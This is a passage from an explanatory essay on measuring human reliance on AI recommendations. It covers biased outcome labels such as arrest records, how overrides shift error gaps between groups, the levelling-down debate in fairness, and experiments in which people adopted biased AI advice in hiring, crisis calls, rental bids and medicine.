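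In the second experiment, also from 2021, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton asked participants to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some participants made a prediction before seeing the AI's. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the two conditions. According to Guo and colleagues, those who predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first seems to have brought the rate at which people followed the AI closer to the ideal, without helping them choose when to follow it.

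The third was a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that the rational benchmark was only slightly above the baseline. Guo and colleagues concluded that the experiment was poorly suited to studying whether people and AI can do better together. The experiment also shows a weakness of their measures. Both losses are shares of the possible gain, so when that gain is small, a few mistakes can look like a large loss. The losses can also exceed 100%. If the recruiter in the example had followed the software in 70 randomly chosen disagreements, they would have got 54 right on average, and the discrimination loss would have been 120%.

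Hindsight can also affect the benchmark. When every case is unique, as hotel reviews are, nobody can directly observe how often the AI is right on identical cases. If researchers treat their data as the whole truth, they in effect assume that the ideal decision-maker knows every outcome in advance. This makes the benchmark too high, and unavoidable mistakes can look like discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues used this upper bound in their reanalyses, but they also calculated a lower bound by grouping similar cases, and reached the same conclusions.

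### When the outcome label is wrong

Calculating expected payoffs still requires an outcome label, because the payoff depends on whether a decision matches it. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, distinguish the outcome that decision-makers care about from the proxy in the data. An employer cares about job performance, for example, but may have only managers' reviews on record. Of the 72 experiments on AI-assisted decisions they examined, 66 assumed that the proxy and the real outcome were the same, that the person and the AI had the same information, and that the decision didn't affect the outcome. These assumptions are harmless for a task like counting jellybeans, but not for deciding who goes to jail.

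Courts use risk assessment tools to predict who will commit a crime, but these tools are trained on arrest records. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, cite surveys suggesting that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. Unequal policing seems to matter less for violent crime, but most arrests are for lesser offences. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) estimates the racial bias in a widely used dataset from COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The gap in recorded reoffending between otherwise similar Black and white people was between 12% and 19%, depending on the method. The study treats this gap as a strong indication, but not proof,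 of bias in the arrest data.

To see how this affects measures of reliance, suppose a tool recommends detaining 20 defendants from group A and 20 from group B, and a judge releases all 40. Five people in each group commit a new crime and 15 do not. Police catch three of the five offenders in group A. They patrol group B's neighbourhoods more heavily, catch all five offenders there, and also arrest four people who have committed no crime.

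| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Released against the recommendation | 20 | 20 |
| Commit a new crime | 5 | 5 |
| Re-arrested after committing a crime | 3 | 5 |
| Re-arrested without committing a crime | 0 | 4 |
| Justified overrides (no new crime) | 15 | 15 |
| Overrides scored as corrective (no re-arrest) | 17 | 11 |

The judge was right to override the tool in 75% of cases in both groups. Scoring the overrides by re-arrest makes the judge appear right in 85% of cases in group A and 55% in group B, because two unjustified overrides in group A count as corrective and four justified ones in group B count as detrimental. A court administrator who saw only the re-arrest scores might urge the judge to follow the tool more often for group B, which would jail more people who would have committed no crime.

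The problem remains under the expectation standard. In the example, 45% of the people released from group B are re-arrested, compared with 15% from group A. A perfectly rational judge rewarded for predicting re-arrest correctly would therefore be more willing to detain people from group B.

Guerdan and colleagues point out that field studies have found professionals who seemed to rely too little on AI when the real problem was a badly chosen prediction target. As of 2023, they knew of no experiment on how to tell this justified scepticism from a dislike of algorithms.

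#### When the decision changes the outcome

A recommendation can also look wrong because following it worked. Suppose software flags ten students as likely to fail, their teacher gets all ten a tutor, and six of them pass. Those six count as false alarms, and as cases of detrimental adherence by the teacher, even if they passed because of the tutoring. Scoring these recommendations properly would require knowing whether each student would have passed without a tutor.

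A correct prediction doesn't always determine the right decision. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that courts use the same risk predictions to decide on detention and on supervised release, which can mean anything from electronic monitoring to help from a counsellor. A judge may accept that a defendant is likely to miss a court date and still think jail is too harsh a way to prevent it. If the judge releases the defendant, who then fails to appear, the release counts as a detrimental override in the data, although the judge never disputed the prediction.

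### Outcomes that nobody observes

In the example of the 40 released defendants, every override had a recorded outcome. If the judge had detained some of them, nobody would know whether those people would have committed a crime. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It also arises in hiring, since an employer never sees how rejected applicants would have performed.

Suppose a tool recommends detaining 100 defendants. The judge detains 60 and releases 40, of whom 10 reoffend. Suppose also that the police catch every offender and nobody else, so the label is perfect. Then 30 of the judge's overrides were corrective and 10 were detrimental. But the judge's discernment also depends on how many of the 60 detained people would have reoffended, and the data are consistent with any number from 0 to 60.

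| Detained people who would have reoffended | Wrong recommendations overridden | Correct recommendations overridden |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 of 30 (100%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| 15 | 30 of 75 (40%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| 0 | 30 of 90 (33%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |

The judge may have spotted every mistake the tool made, or chosen whom to release no better than chance, or worse. Comparing groups is even harder, because a judge may detain one group more often, which leaves fewer recorded outcomes for that group.

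The same gap affects the tool's training. As *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains, a model trained only on observed outcomes learns about the kinds of people whose outcomes became visible because of a human decision. Some kinds of defendant may have no observed outcomes at all. In New Hampshire, for instance, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial.

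Statisticians can estimate the missing outcomes if they make assumptions. They usually assume that, among people who look alike in the data, those the judge released and those the judge detained are equally risky. The judge must also have released some people of every type. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives point estimates under assumptions of this kind, but if the judge knows things that aren't in the data, its methods can only narrow the answer to a range. This seriously limits research on reliance, because a judge who is good at overriding a tool probably has information that the tool lacks.

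### Working with imperfect labels

One response to these problems is to look for a better label, and researchers studying courts often count only re-arrests for violent crimes. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) reports that the racial composition of violent offenders is roughly the same in victims' reports as in arrest records, but it does not treat this as enough to make re-arrest a reliable proxy. Leaving out lesser offences also excludes most arrests, which leaves fewer outcomes to analyse, and it ignores many crimes that a court may care about.

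*The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) uses national surveys on crime victims and drug use to estimate what share of crimes lead to an arrest in each group. It then divides each group's arrests by that share to estimate how many crimes the group committed. If police make 30 arrests in each of two groups, but 60% of crimes lead to an arrest in one and 30% in the other, the groups committed about 50 and 100 crimes. This can correct a comparison between groups, but it can't show which individuals committed the uncounted crimes, so it can't establish whether a particular override was justified.

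Collecting more data does not solve the problem if the new labels have the same bias, and *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) warns that it can be harmful.

#### Expert panels

In medicine, researchers often ask several experts to judge each case and take the majority view as the truth. This works well against independent mistakes. If three experts each have an independent 20% chance of misjudging a case, the majority will be wrong 10.4% of the time. But if all three share a prejudice that leads them to misjudge the same 20% of cases, the majority will be wrong in all of those cases. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also points out that a majority vote assumes there is a single right answer, which is doubtful for questions such as whether a comment is offensive.

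*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) uses expert decisions as labels where experts consistently make the same decision, and recorded outcomes elsewhere. In simulations, this method performed better than the alternatives, including when some outcomes were missing, but not when the experts were consistent because of a shared bias. When such a method is used to measure reliance, a panel from the decision-maker's own profession may also approve of overrides for the wrong reasons.

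Experts who see the AI's output while labeling cases may copy its mistakes, which would make the AI look more accurate than it is. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) therefore compares AI-assisted labels with a reference standard from independent radiologists. Expert panels seem most useful when they work without the AI and can examine evidence that the original decision-maker didn't have.

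#### Several labels, and how wrong they would have to be

Guerdan and colleagues recommend checking results against several proxies. A study of child welfare, for example, could use confirmed abuse, placement in foster care and hospital admissions. If an override looks detrimental by one proxy and corrective by the others, the first proxy may be the problem. Agreement between proxies is weaker evidence if they share a source, as re-arrest and reconviction do, since both depend on policing.

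Proxies can also reveal that a tool is predicting something it shouldn't. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, tests whether a tool predicts acceptable outcomes better than an unacceptable one, such as race. A model trained to predict law students' first-year grades failed the test. For 91% of the students, it predicted whether they were white better than it predicted their grades or whether they passed the bar exam. The test could not establish that COMPAS scores predict re-arrest better than they predict being Black or being under 25. Coston treats a failed test as inconclusive, and a tool that passes could still be predicting a poor proxy for crime.

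Another option is to keep the flawed label and calculate how wrong it would have to be to change the conclusion. Fogliato and colleagues did this for COMPAS, whose scores appeared equally well calibrated for Black and white defendants. They found that 20 white defendants who reoffended without being caught could overturn this result, if all 20 had a risk score of 8 out of 10. When they spread these defendants more realistically over several scores, it took 30. In data from Pennsylvania, a tool that appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders could be well calibrated if about 7% of the white people who reoffended had escaped arrest.

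The same calculation works for overrides. In the judge example, 17 overrides in group A and 11 in group B are labeled corrective, so six wrong labels would be enough to account for the whole difference. Reporting this number lets readers debate whether six is plausible, given what is known about local policing.

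## How adhering and overriding change error gaps between groups

If the outcome labels are reliable, researchers can score both the recommendations and the final decisions. The error gap between groups in the final decisions then depends on the gap in the recommendations and on which recommendations people override. Schoeffer and colleagues' accuracy formulas cover all cases together, but similar reasoning works for one group and one kind of error at a time.

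### A formula for the gap

Take the capable applicants in one group. The software wrongly recommends rejecting a share $f$ of them. The recruiter overrides a share $c$ of these wrong recommendations (corrective overrides) and a share $d$ of the correct ones (detrimental overrides). Capable applicants can then miss out in two ways:

- The software recommends rejecting them and the recruiter agrees. Their share is $f(1-c)$.
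- The software recommends inviting them and the recruiter turns them down. Their share is $(1-f)d$.

Adding the two gives the group's false negative rate after the recruiter has decided:

$$\text{final error} = f(1-c) + (1-f)d = d + f(1-c-d).$$

For applicants who could not do the job, the same formula gives the false positive rate, with $f$, $c$ and $d$ measured among those applicants.

Now suppose there are two groups, A and B, and that $c$ and $d$ are the same for both. Subtracting one group's error from the other's removes the first $d$, which leaves

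$$\text{final gap} = (1-c-d)\,(f_B - f_A).$$

Discernment depends on the difference between $c$ and $d$, but the gap in error rates between groups depends on their sum. Suppose the software wrongly recommends rejecting 10% of capable applicants in group A and 30% in group B. A recruiter who overrides 55% of the wrong recommendations and none of the correct ones lowers the false negative rates to 4.5% and 13.5%, a gap of 9 percentage points. A recruiter who overrides 55% of the correct recommendations and none of the wrong ones raises the rates to 59.5% and 68.5%, which is also a gap of 9 percentage points.

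A recruiter who ignored the software and tossed a coin would close the gap but reject half of the capable applicants in each group. If $c$ and $d$ add up to more than 100%, the gap reverses. With $c$ at 90% and $d$ at 20%, group A has the higher error rate, 19% against 17%, because the software made more correct recommendations about group A for the recruiter to override.

### Four recruiters

The table compares four recruiters who use this software. The last column assumes 100 capable applicants in each group.

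| Recruiter | Wrong recommendations overridden | Correct recommendations overridden | False negative rate, A | False negative rate, B | Gap | Capable people rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 0% | 0% | 10% | 30% | 20 points | 40 |
| Overrides with discernment | 50% | 5% | 9.5% | 18.5% | 9 points | 28 |
| Overrides at random | 30% | 30% | 34% | 42% | 8 points | 76 |
| Notices errors unequally | 90% in A, 20% in B | 5% | 5.5% | 27.5% | 22 points | 33 |

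The recruiter who overrides at random has the smallest gap but rejects almost twice as many capable people as the software would alone. Random overrides narrow the gap because each one either corrects a wrong recommendation or introduces a new error. Group B receives more wrong recommendations, so it gains more from the corrections and loses less from the new errors.

The recruiter who notices the AI's errors more often in one group than in the other produces the widest gap, although both groups are better off than if the recruiter had followed every recommendation. Group A gains 4.5 points and group B gains 2.5.

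Even the discerning recruiter lowers group A's error rate by only half a point, compared with 11.5 points for group B. To improve on software that is right 90% of the time, a recruiter must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a correct one, and this recruiter is 10 times as likely. If they had overridden 10% of the correct recommendations instead of 5%, they would have raised group A's error rate from 10% to 14%, while still lowering group B's to 22%.

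The formula describes decisions that people have already made and is less useful for predicting the effect of improving the software for group B. Schoeffer and colleagues cite research in which people quickly came to over-rely on high-performing automation but under-relied on less reliable automation. A better system could therefore change $c$ and $d$ as well as $f$.

### When the recommendations treat both groups equally

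People can also create a gap that the recommendations did not have. If the software's error rate $f$ is the same for both groups, the final gap is

$$(1-f)(d_B - d_A) + f(c_A - c_B).$$

At an error rate of 20%, a 10-point difference between groups in how often the recruiter overrides correct recommendations produces an 8-point gap in error rates, while the same difference in how often they catch wrong ones produces a 2-point gap. The recruiter would have to catch, for example, 60% of the mistakes about group A and 20% of those about group B to create an 8-point gap that way. As the software improves, differences in detrimental overrides matter more, because there are more correct recommendations to override and fewer mistakes to miss. The recruiter in the earlier example who was warier about group B created a gap through detrimental overrides.

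Selective overriding can also narrow one gap while opening another. Suppose the software wrongly recommends inviting 10% of the incapable applicants in each group. The recruiter worries that the software is unfair to group B, so they invite a fifth of the group B applicants it recommended rejecting, whether or not they are capable. Group B's false negative rate falls from 30% to 24%, which narrows the gap in false negative rates from 20 points to 14. But its false positive rate rises from 10% to 28%, which opens an 18-point gap in false positive rates. In the 2024 experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues, a shift in the types of error cut one gap from 19.3 to 9.7 points without any improvement in discernment.

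Reliance can therefore affect error gaps by three routes:

- **Following biased advice:** the software makes more mistakes about one group, and people let them through.
- **Noticing errors unequally:** people catch a larger share of the mistakes about one group than about the other.
- **Overriding selectively:** people are readier to override recommendations about one group, or one kind of recommendation about it, whether or not the recommendations are correct.

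Researchers can't distinguish between these from final error rates alone, so they also need $c$ and $d$ for each group and each kind of error. Different causes require different remedies, since more accurate software would do little about a recruiter who rejects group B's applicants even when the software recommends them.

### Reporting the gap together with the error rates

Anyone who saw only the gaps in the table would prefer the recruiter who overrides at random. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) complain that research on fair algorithms usually reports only the difference between groups' results, not the results themselves. They ran the introductory example for FairLearn, a popular software toolkit, three times, with a different kind of parity each time. In every run, the gap narrowed partly because the model's results got worse for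 the better-off group, which the difference alone would not have shown.

They call this levelling down. In the clearest cases, it harms the better-off group and benefits nobody. They illustrate it with an imaginary system for predicting lung cancer that misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers first reclassify some uncertain Black patients as high-risk. This finds more cancers but also raises more false alarms, which seems worthwhile. If a gap remains and the developers can't help Black patients further without an unacceptable loss of accuracy, they can still narrow it by reclassifying some white patients as low-risk, so that the system misses more cancers among white patients.

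A doctor's overrides could close the error gap between two groups without helping the group with more errors. Suppose a system misses 30% of cancers in Black patients and 10% in white patients. If a doctor follows it for Black patients but dismisses two in nine of its correct warnings about white patients, the doctor will miss 30% of cancers in both groups.

Algorithms often level down because they are designed to equalise some rate while losing as little accuracy as possible. This usually means changing the decisions where the model's predictions are least certain, in both groups. Doctors and recruiters aren't solving this optimisation problem, but a manager who judged them only by the gap would give them a similar incentive, since making more mistakes about the better-off group may be easier than making fewer about the other.

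Equalizing error rates between groups can greatly reduce accuracy. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, tested several fairness methods on predictions from US census survey data. Setting separate decision thresholds for each group to equalize their error rates reduced accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both overall and for the combination of race and sex that the model served worst. When positive and negative cases were given equal weight, the losses were smaller, at 5.7 and 3.2 points respectively. Tomar's explanation is that equal error rates limit a model's performance for every group to what it can achieve for the group that is hardest to predict.

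The same study shows why it helps to report accuracy too. When this method narrowed a race or sex gap, it kept accuracy within one point of the original model's in only 1.7% of cases, so an auditor with that limit would have rejected nearly all of them. Nobody could override these models, but the four recruiters' results are a reason to publish each group's error rates beside the gap as well.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, found that Meta's 2022 legal settlement with the US Department of Justice also allows the company to level down, reducing disparities in who sees housing adverts by showing them to fewer people overall.

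### Is a smaller gap with more errors fairer?

Philosophers have debated a general version of this question for decades. If equality is good in itself, then making everyone equally badly off is an improvement in at least one respect, even though nobody benefits. Many people find this absurd, which is the basis of the levelling-down objection to valuing equality in itself. The objection rests on the idea that one outcome can't be better than another unless it is better for somebody. Mittelstadt and colleagues recount an extreme example from Christiano and Braynen, in which a lifeboat with three passengers will sink unless one goes overboard, and equality of welfare seems to favour letting all three drown.

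The few strict egalitarians, who care only about equality, can accept this conclusion. Most egalitarians are pluralists, who also value welfare, and they can say that the random recruiter's decisions are better than the software's in one respect but much worse overall. Christiano and Braynen instead revise the principle of equality so that it favours outcomes in which everyone is better off over those in which everyone is worse off. Campbell Brown thinks the critics need to explain what it means for one thing to be better than another "in a respect".

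Other theories avoid the objection because they don't treat equality as valuable in itself. Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for the worse off. Under a maximin rule, only the worst-off group's outcome matters, and sufficientarians want everyone to have enough.

These theories disagree less about the four recruiters than one might expect:

| Standard | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
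| Smallest gap | Random, discerning, follows everything, unequal |
| Lowest error rate for the worse-off group | Discerning, unequal, follows everything, random |
| Fewest errors in total | Discerning, unequal, follows everything, random |

A prioritarian would agree with the last two rankings. A pluralist could prefer the random recruiter to the discerning one only if narrowing the gap by one point mattered more to them than avoiding over 23 points of extra errors in each group. It is harder to compare the recruiter who follows every recommendation with the one who notices errors unequally. Both groups do better under the unequal recruiter, but the gap grows by 2 points, and a pluralist might object that group B's applicants get less careful attention.

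This objection has some force, since a gap can do harm beyond the errors themselves. Mittelstadt and colleagues discuss how unequal treatment can stigmatise people and undermine solidarity, but they argue that levelling down can do this too. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its swimming pools, the city closed them all. This left Black and white residents equally without public pools, but it still expressed contempt for the Black residents.

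#### The case for equal error rates

Kuppler and colleagues, whom Mittelstadt and colleagues cite as defenders of strict equality, see no obvious reason why some people should deserve or need a higher risk of prediction errors than others. Mittelstadt and colleagues reply that this ignores the harm of additional errors, such as missed cancers. Both points seem right. Nobody deserves a higher chance of a missed diagnosis because of their race, but it doesn't follow that raising another group's chance to match is an acceptable remedy.

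Levelling down is easier to defend when it leads to something better. Mittelstadt and colleagues give two kinds of example:

- **Removing an unfair advantage.** Many American colleges have spent far more on men's sport than on women's. If they can't afford to raise women's funding to the same level, fairness may require spending less on men.
- **Forcing a change.** Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts considered whether same-sex couples could marry. By analogy, a developer could temporarily worsen a model for the group it serves best, so that customers would not accept it until it worked for everyone.

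They doubt that either defence often applies to algorithms. Funding is scarce, so one team's share limits another's, but detecting cancer in a white patient doesn't prevent a doctor from detecting it in a Black patient. Hiring falls in between, because if there are only 50 interviews, inviting more people from one group means inviting fewer from the other, and some loss to the better-off group may be unavoidable.

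#### Standards that do not reward levelling down

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with a minimum standard for every group, such as finding at least a certain share of cancers. Making results worse for the better-off group then no longer counts as an improvement. In their demonstration on a standard dataset, raising the minimum rate of positive decisions increased women's rate until it matched men's, and then both rose together. Accuracy was usually lower than standard methods achieved for the same gap.

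*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) similarly contrasts two ways of building fairness into a model that accepts or rejects people. Giving fairness more weight can mean accepting fewer people from the advantaged group if the fairness measure is based on the gap. With a Rawlsian measure, named after the philosopher John Rawls, giving fairness more weight never lowers any group's acceptance rate before the model goes into use.

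A third approach is to fix the total benefit. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulated a platform that had to show an important advert equally to two groups. Under strong competition from other adverts, the platform did best by showing it less to the better-off group, and neither group benefited. Fixing the total number of times the advert appeared meant that at least one group had to gain. Fixing the number of interviews would not protect capable applicants in the same way, because a recruiter could interview people who can't do the job instead.

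Of the four recruiters, only the discerning one would meet a maximum false negative rate of 20% in each group. With a maximum of 28%, the one who notices errors unequally would also qualify. Mittelstadt and colleagues think the maximum should depend on how much harm errors do in each setting. Even the 20% maximum would allow unequal treatment, such as false negative rates of 1% for group A and 19% for group B.

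## When people follow wrong advice, and for which groups

The four recruiters are imaginary, but researchers have also given real people biased advice from such systems, and much of the bias ended up in their final decisions. In one experiment, the gap between two groups widened even though the system was about equally accurate for both.

### Why biased advice gets through

People often follow biased advice because they can't see the bias. Bias is a pattern across many cases, and a recruiter judges one case at a time. If software recommends rejecting a Black applicant, the recruiter can't see that it would have recommended inviting a white applicant with the same CV. The recruiter could still notice that the applicant is capable, but only by judging the application independently, which can be difficult for several reasons.

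One of them is anchoring, the tendency for a judgment to stay close to a figure or answer that the person has already seen. When the advice is a number, the effect on a gap between groups is simple to calculate. If a person would have chosen a value $c$ unaided, the system advises $a$, and the person moves a share $w$ of the way towards the advice, then

$$\text{final value} = c + w(a-c).$$

Suppose someone bidding for a room would offer any host 150 dollars. Software predicts that a white host will accept 150 dollars, but that a Black host with a similar room will accept 120. If the bidder moves halfway towards the advice, they offer the white host 150 dollars and the Black host 135. The gap between the bids is half the gap in the software's predictions, although the bidder started out unbiased and never noticed anything wrong. People's decisions can therefore be less biased than the advice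 even if nobody detected the bias.

People tend to defer more to advice they see before deciding. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a Columbia DBMI article about AI health advice, quotes a researcher who found particularly strong deference among physicians who first saw an explanation written by a language model.

Automation bias is the related tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it, and limited attention makes it more likely. In 2025, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary-care physicians to answer 18 messages from fictitious patients using AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, according to PCMED Project's summary of the study, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Medical Economics reported that all but one of the physicians sent at least one faulty reply.

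People may also believe that the system knows better than they do, and training doesn't necessarily protect them. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult ChatGPT about six fictitious cases, and about 70% did. The researchers had planted serious errors in the suggestions shown to half of the physicians, and that half scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

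Finally, people may check advice less carefully when it fits a stereotype they hold. An experiment on hiring can test this because some of its biased advice fitted a common stereotype and some contradicted it.

### Hiring advice that favours one group

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to screen applicants for 16 occupations, half high-status (such as construction manager) and half low-status (such as housekeeper). In each scenario, participants had four minutes to choose three of five men to interview. Two of the men were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified. Anyone who didn't choose him had to choose two men from one group and one from the other.

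Participants first chose candidates without AI. They then completed three scenarios with simulated AI recommendations, one neutral and two biased. Neutral advice recommended one candidate from each group. Severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. To set the moderate bias, the researchers had three real language models rank similar CVs and copied how often the models favoured white candidates. The models favoured white candidates for both kinds of job. Other participants saw the same degree of bias in the opposite direction.

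The table gives the share of scenarios in which the AI and the participants favoured white candidates.

| Advice | AI, high-status jobs | People, high-status jobs | AI, low-status jobs | People, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderately pro-white | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderately against | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severely pro-white | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
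| Severely against | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

When the advice was moderately biased, people's preferences matched the AI's almost exactly, although not every shift from their unaided choices was statistically significant. People measurably resisted only severely biased advice, and even then their preferences ended up within 9 to 15 percentage points of the AI's. In those cases, they moved about 80% of the way from their unaided choices towards the AI's for high-status jobs, and 67% to 74% of the way for low-status jobs.

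Based on these figures, participants without AI chose about 75% of the qualified candidates from each group for high-status jobs. With severely pro-white advice, they chose about 95% of the qualified white candidates and 55% of the others. That is close to the widest gap the task allowed, because a participant with three places to fill had to choose at least one qualified candidate from each group.

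For high-status jobs, people followed the severely biased system about equally often whether or not its advice fit a stereotype. They favoured white candidates 90% of the time when the system did, and favoured the other candidates 91% of the time when the bias ran the other way. Participants' own associations between race and status didn't predict their choices, whether the researchers measured them with a reaction-time test or asked about them directly.

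Having a low opinion of the advice protected people only in some cases. Participants who said the recommendations weren't important to them changed their choices by just 4% on average when severe bias matched the stereotype, but by 49% when it contradicted it. Perhaps the familiar kind of bias made them suspicious. This analysis was exploratory, so the result is tentative and needs further research.

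How well this result applies to real recruiters depends on how closely matched their candidates are. The four qualified men were about equally good, so no single recommendation was wrong, and following the AI in any one scenario was a harmless way to break a tie. The harm appears only when the choices are added up across scenarios, and each participant saw severe bias only once. The experiment is strong evidence that people adopt an AI's bias when candidates are hard to separate, but much weaker evidence that they would turn away someone clearly better. Participants also weren't always attentive, and the researchers discarded 15% of the original scenarios because people had chosen the unqualified man.

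### Emergency calls

A hotline worker who follows a bad recommendation about whether to send the police to someone in a mental health crisis is doing more than settling a close decision. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2021 experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts read eight summaries of calls to a crisis hotline, all about men. Participants could send medical help or call the police, and were told to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described him as African-American or Caucasian, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

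Some participants had no AI. The others received advice from GPT-2, an early language model that the researchers had trained further for the task. Training on only 2,000 short example sentences made one version suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Some people saw the advice as an instruction, such as to call for police help, while others saw only a flag when the model detected a risk of violence.

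The table shows the odds of calling the police for African-American men relative to Caucasian men, and for Muslim men relative to men whose religion the summary didn't mention. A ratio of 1 means equal odds.

| | No AI | Biased instructions | Biased flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, African-American men | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians, Muslim men | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts, African-American men | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
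| Non-experts, Muslim men | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the biased instructions produced statistically significant differences. If a clinician called the police for 40% of Caucasian men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean calling the police for about 51% of African-American men in the same situations.

Clinical experience didn't help people spot the biased system. An instruction to call the police multiplied the odds that a clinician would call them by 2.74 when it came from the unbiased model and by 2.82 when it came from the biased one.

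They did respond to flags from the unbiased model (odds ratio 1.57), but not to those from the biased one (0.87). Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model may have flagged an implausible number of calls. They conclude that flags let people keep their original, unbiased judgment, but the estimates are too imprecise to confirm this. For clinicians judging African-American men, the 95% confidence interval with biased flags runs from 0.76 to 1.65, which includes the 1.54 found with instructions.

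Participants may also have been more biased than their decisions without AI showed. The summaries stated the man's race outright, which could have put participants on their guard. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that a subtler cue, such as a name or an accent, might have revealed more bias in those decisions.

### Bids for rented rooms

Both of those decisions had a fixed set of options. *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness* (Wang, Liang and Yin, 2023) reports an experiment with numerical advice, so we can see how far people moved towards it. Participants played travel agents bidding for one-night stays in New York, using real Airbnb listings. A lower bid earned them a larger reward, but they got nothing if it was below the host's asking price. Most participants had software that predicted this price for the first ten listings, and everyone bid unaided on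 the last ten. One version of the software had a strong racial bias and another had very little.

The researchers measured each bid as a share of the client's budget and compared the average bids to Black and white hosts. Among the 459 participants whose data they kept, the median difference was 0.4 percentage points against Black hosts with the low-bias software and 8.2 points with the high-bias software. On a $200 budget, 8.2 points is about $16.

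Two of the ten listings were nearly identical except for the host's race. Participants saw them one after the other, with a note pointing out the difference and the software's earlier prediction still on the screen. A workplace would probably not make a system's bias more visible than this. Yet with the high-bias software, the median bid to the Black host was still lower by 3.2% of the budget.

Participants' bids were less biased than the software's predictions. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that people can partly correct an AI's bias. But people without the software bid about equally to Black and white hosts, so anchoring alone would produce the same result, as in the example of the 150-dollar room.

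Participants also gave the advice different weight depending on the host's race. When the high-bias software predicted a lower price than participants would have bid on their own, they moved further towards it for Black hosts than for white hosts, by a median of 9 percentage points. In the example, this would be like moving 59% of the way towards the advice for the Black host and 50% for the white host, which would lower the bid to the Black host from 135 dollars to about 132. The low-bias software did not have this effect, and when it predicted a higher price than participants would have bid, they raised their bids more readily for Black hosts. Explaining the predictions made the bids slightly more biased.

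However, some of this biased advice may have been correct by the hindsight standard, so the experiment shows people passing on a disparity but not necessarily a mistake. Black hosts in the data charged an average of 135 dollars a night, against 162 for white hosts with similar listings. A participant who followed the software's advice to bid less to a Black host may therefore have predicted the asking price accurately and earned more.

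In the last ten tasks, which participants did without the software, people who had used the high-bias version, the low-bias version or no software did not differ significantly. Wang and colleagues point out that participants had no feedback on their bids, and that ten tasks may be too few to learn a pattern.

### Longer exposure and feedback

A longer experiment by von Felten and colleagues gives some evidence that exposure matters. Participants judged 60 patients with the balanced system and 60 with the one skewed towards dengue fever. The researchers tested whether the skewed system would worsen base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. They told participants that colds were the most common of the three diseases, influenza was common, and dengue was very rare in Europe.

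Before seeing any advice, people chose dengue less often than the common cold, so they hadn't ignored dengue's rarity. But they chose influenza about as often as the cold. Advice from the balanced system then reduced the odds of choosing dengue over a cold by about a fifth, while advice from the skewed system raised them by more than half. As the trials went on, people using the skewed system also became more likely to choose dengue before they saw its advice, and people using the balanced system became less likely to.

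This happened even though people rejected most of the skewed system's advice, according to their reliance scores. They seem to have noticed a problem with the system but still absorbed some of its bias. The sample was small and the analysis of how answers changed over time was exploratory, so the contrast with the rental experiment is only suggestive.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments, with a total of 223 physicians, that tested whether people stop following wrong advice when feedback on results could show them it is wrong. Each physician treated 60 patients with a fictitious disease. An AI system had labeled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

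The patients' labels made no difference to their recovery rates. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered if they got the drug and 20% if they didn't. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

| | Drug works equally for all | Drug does nothing |
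|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

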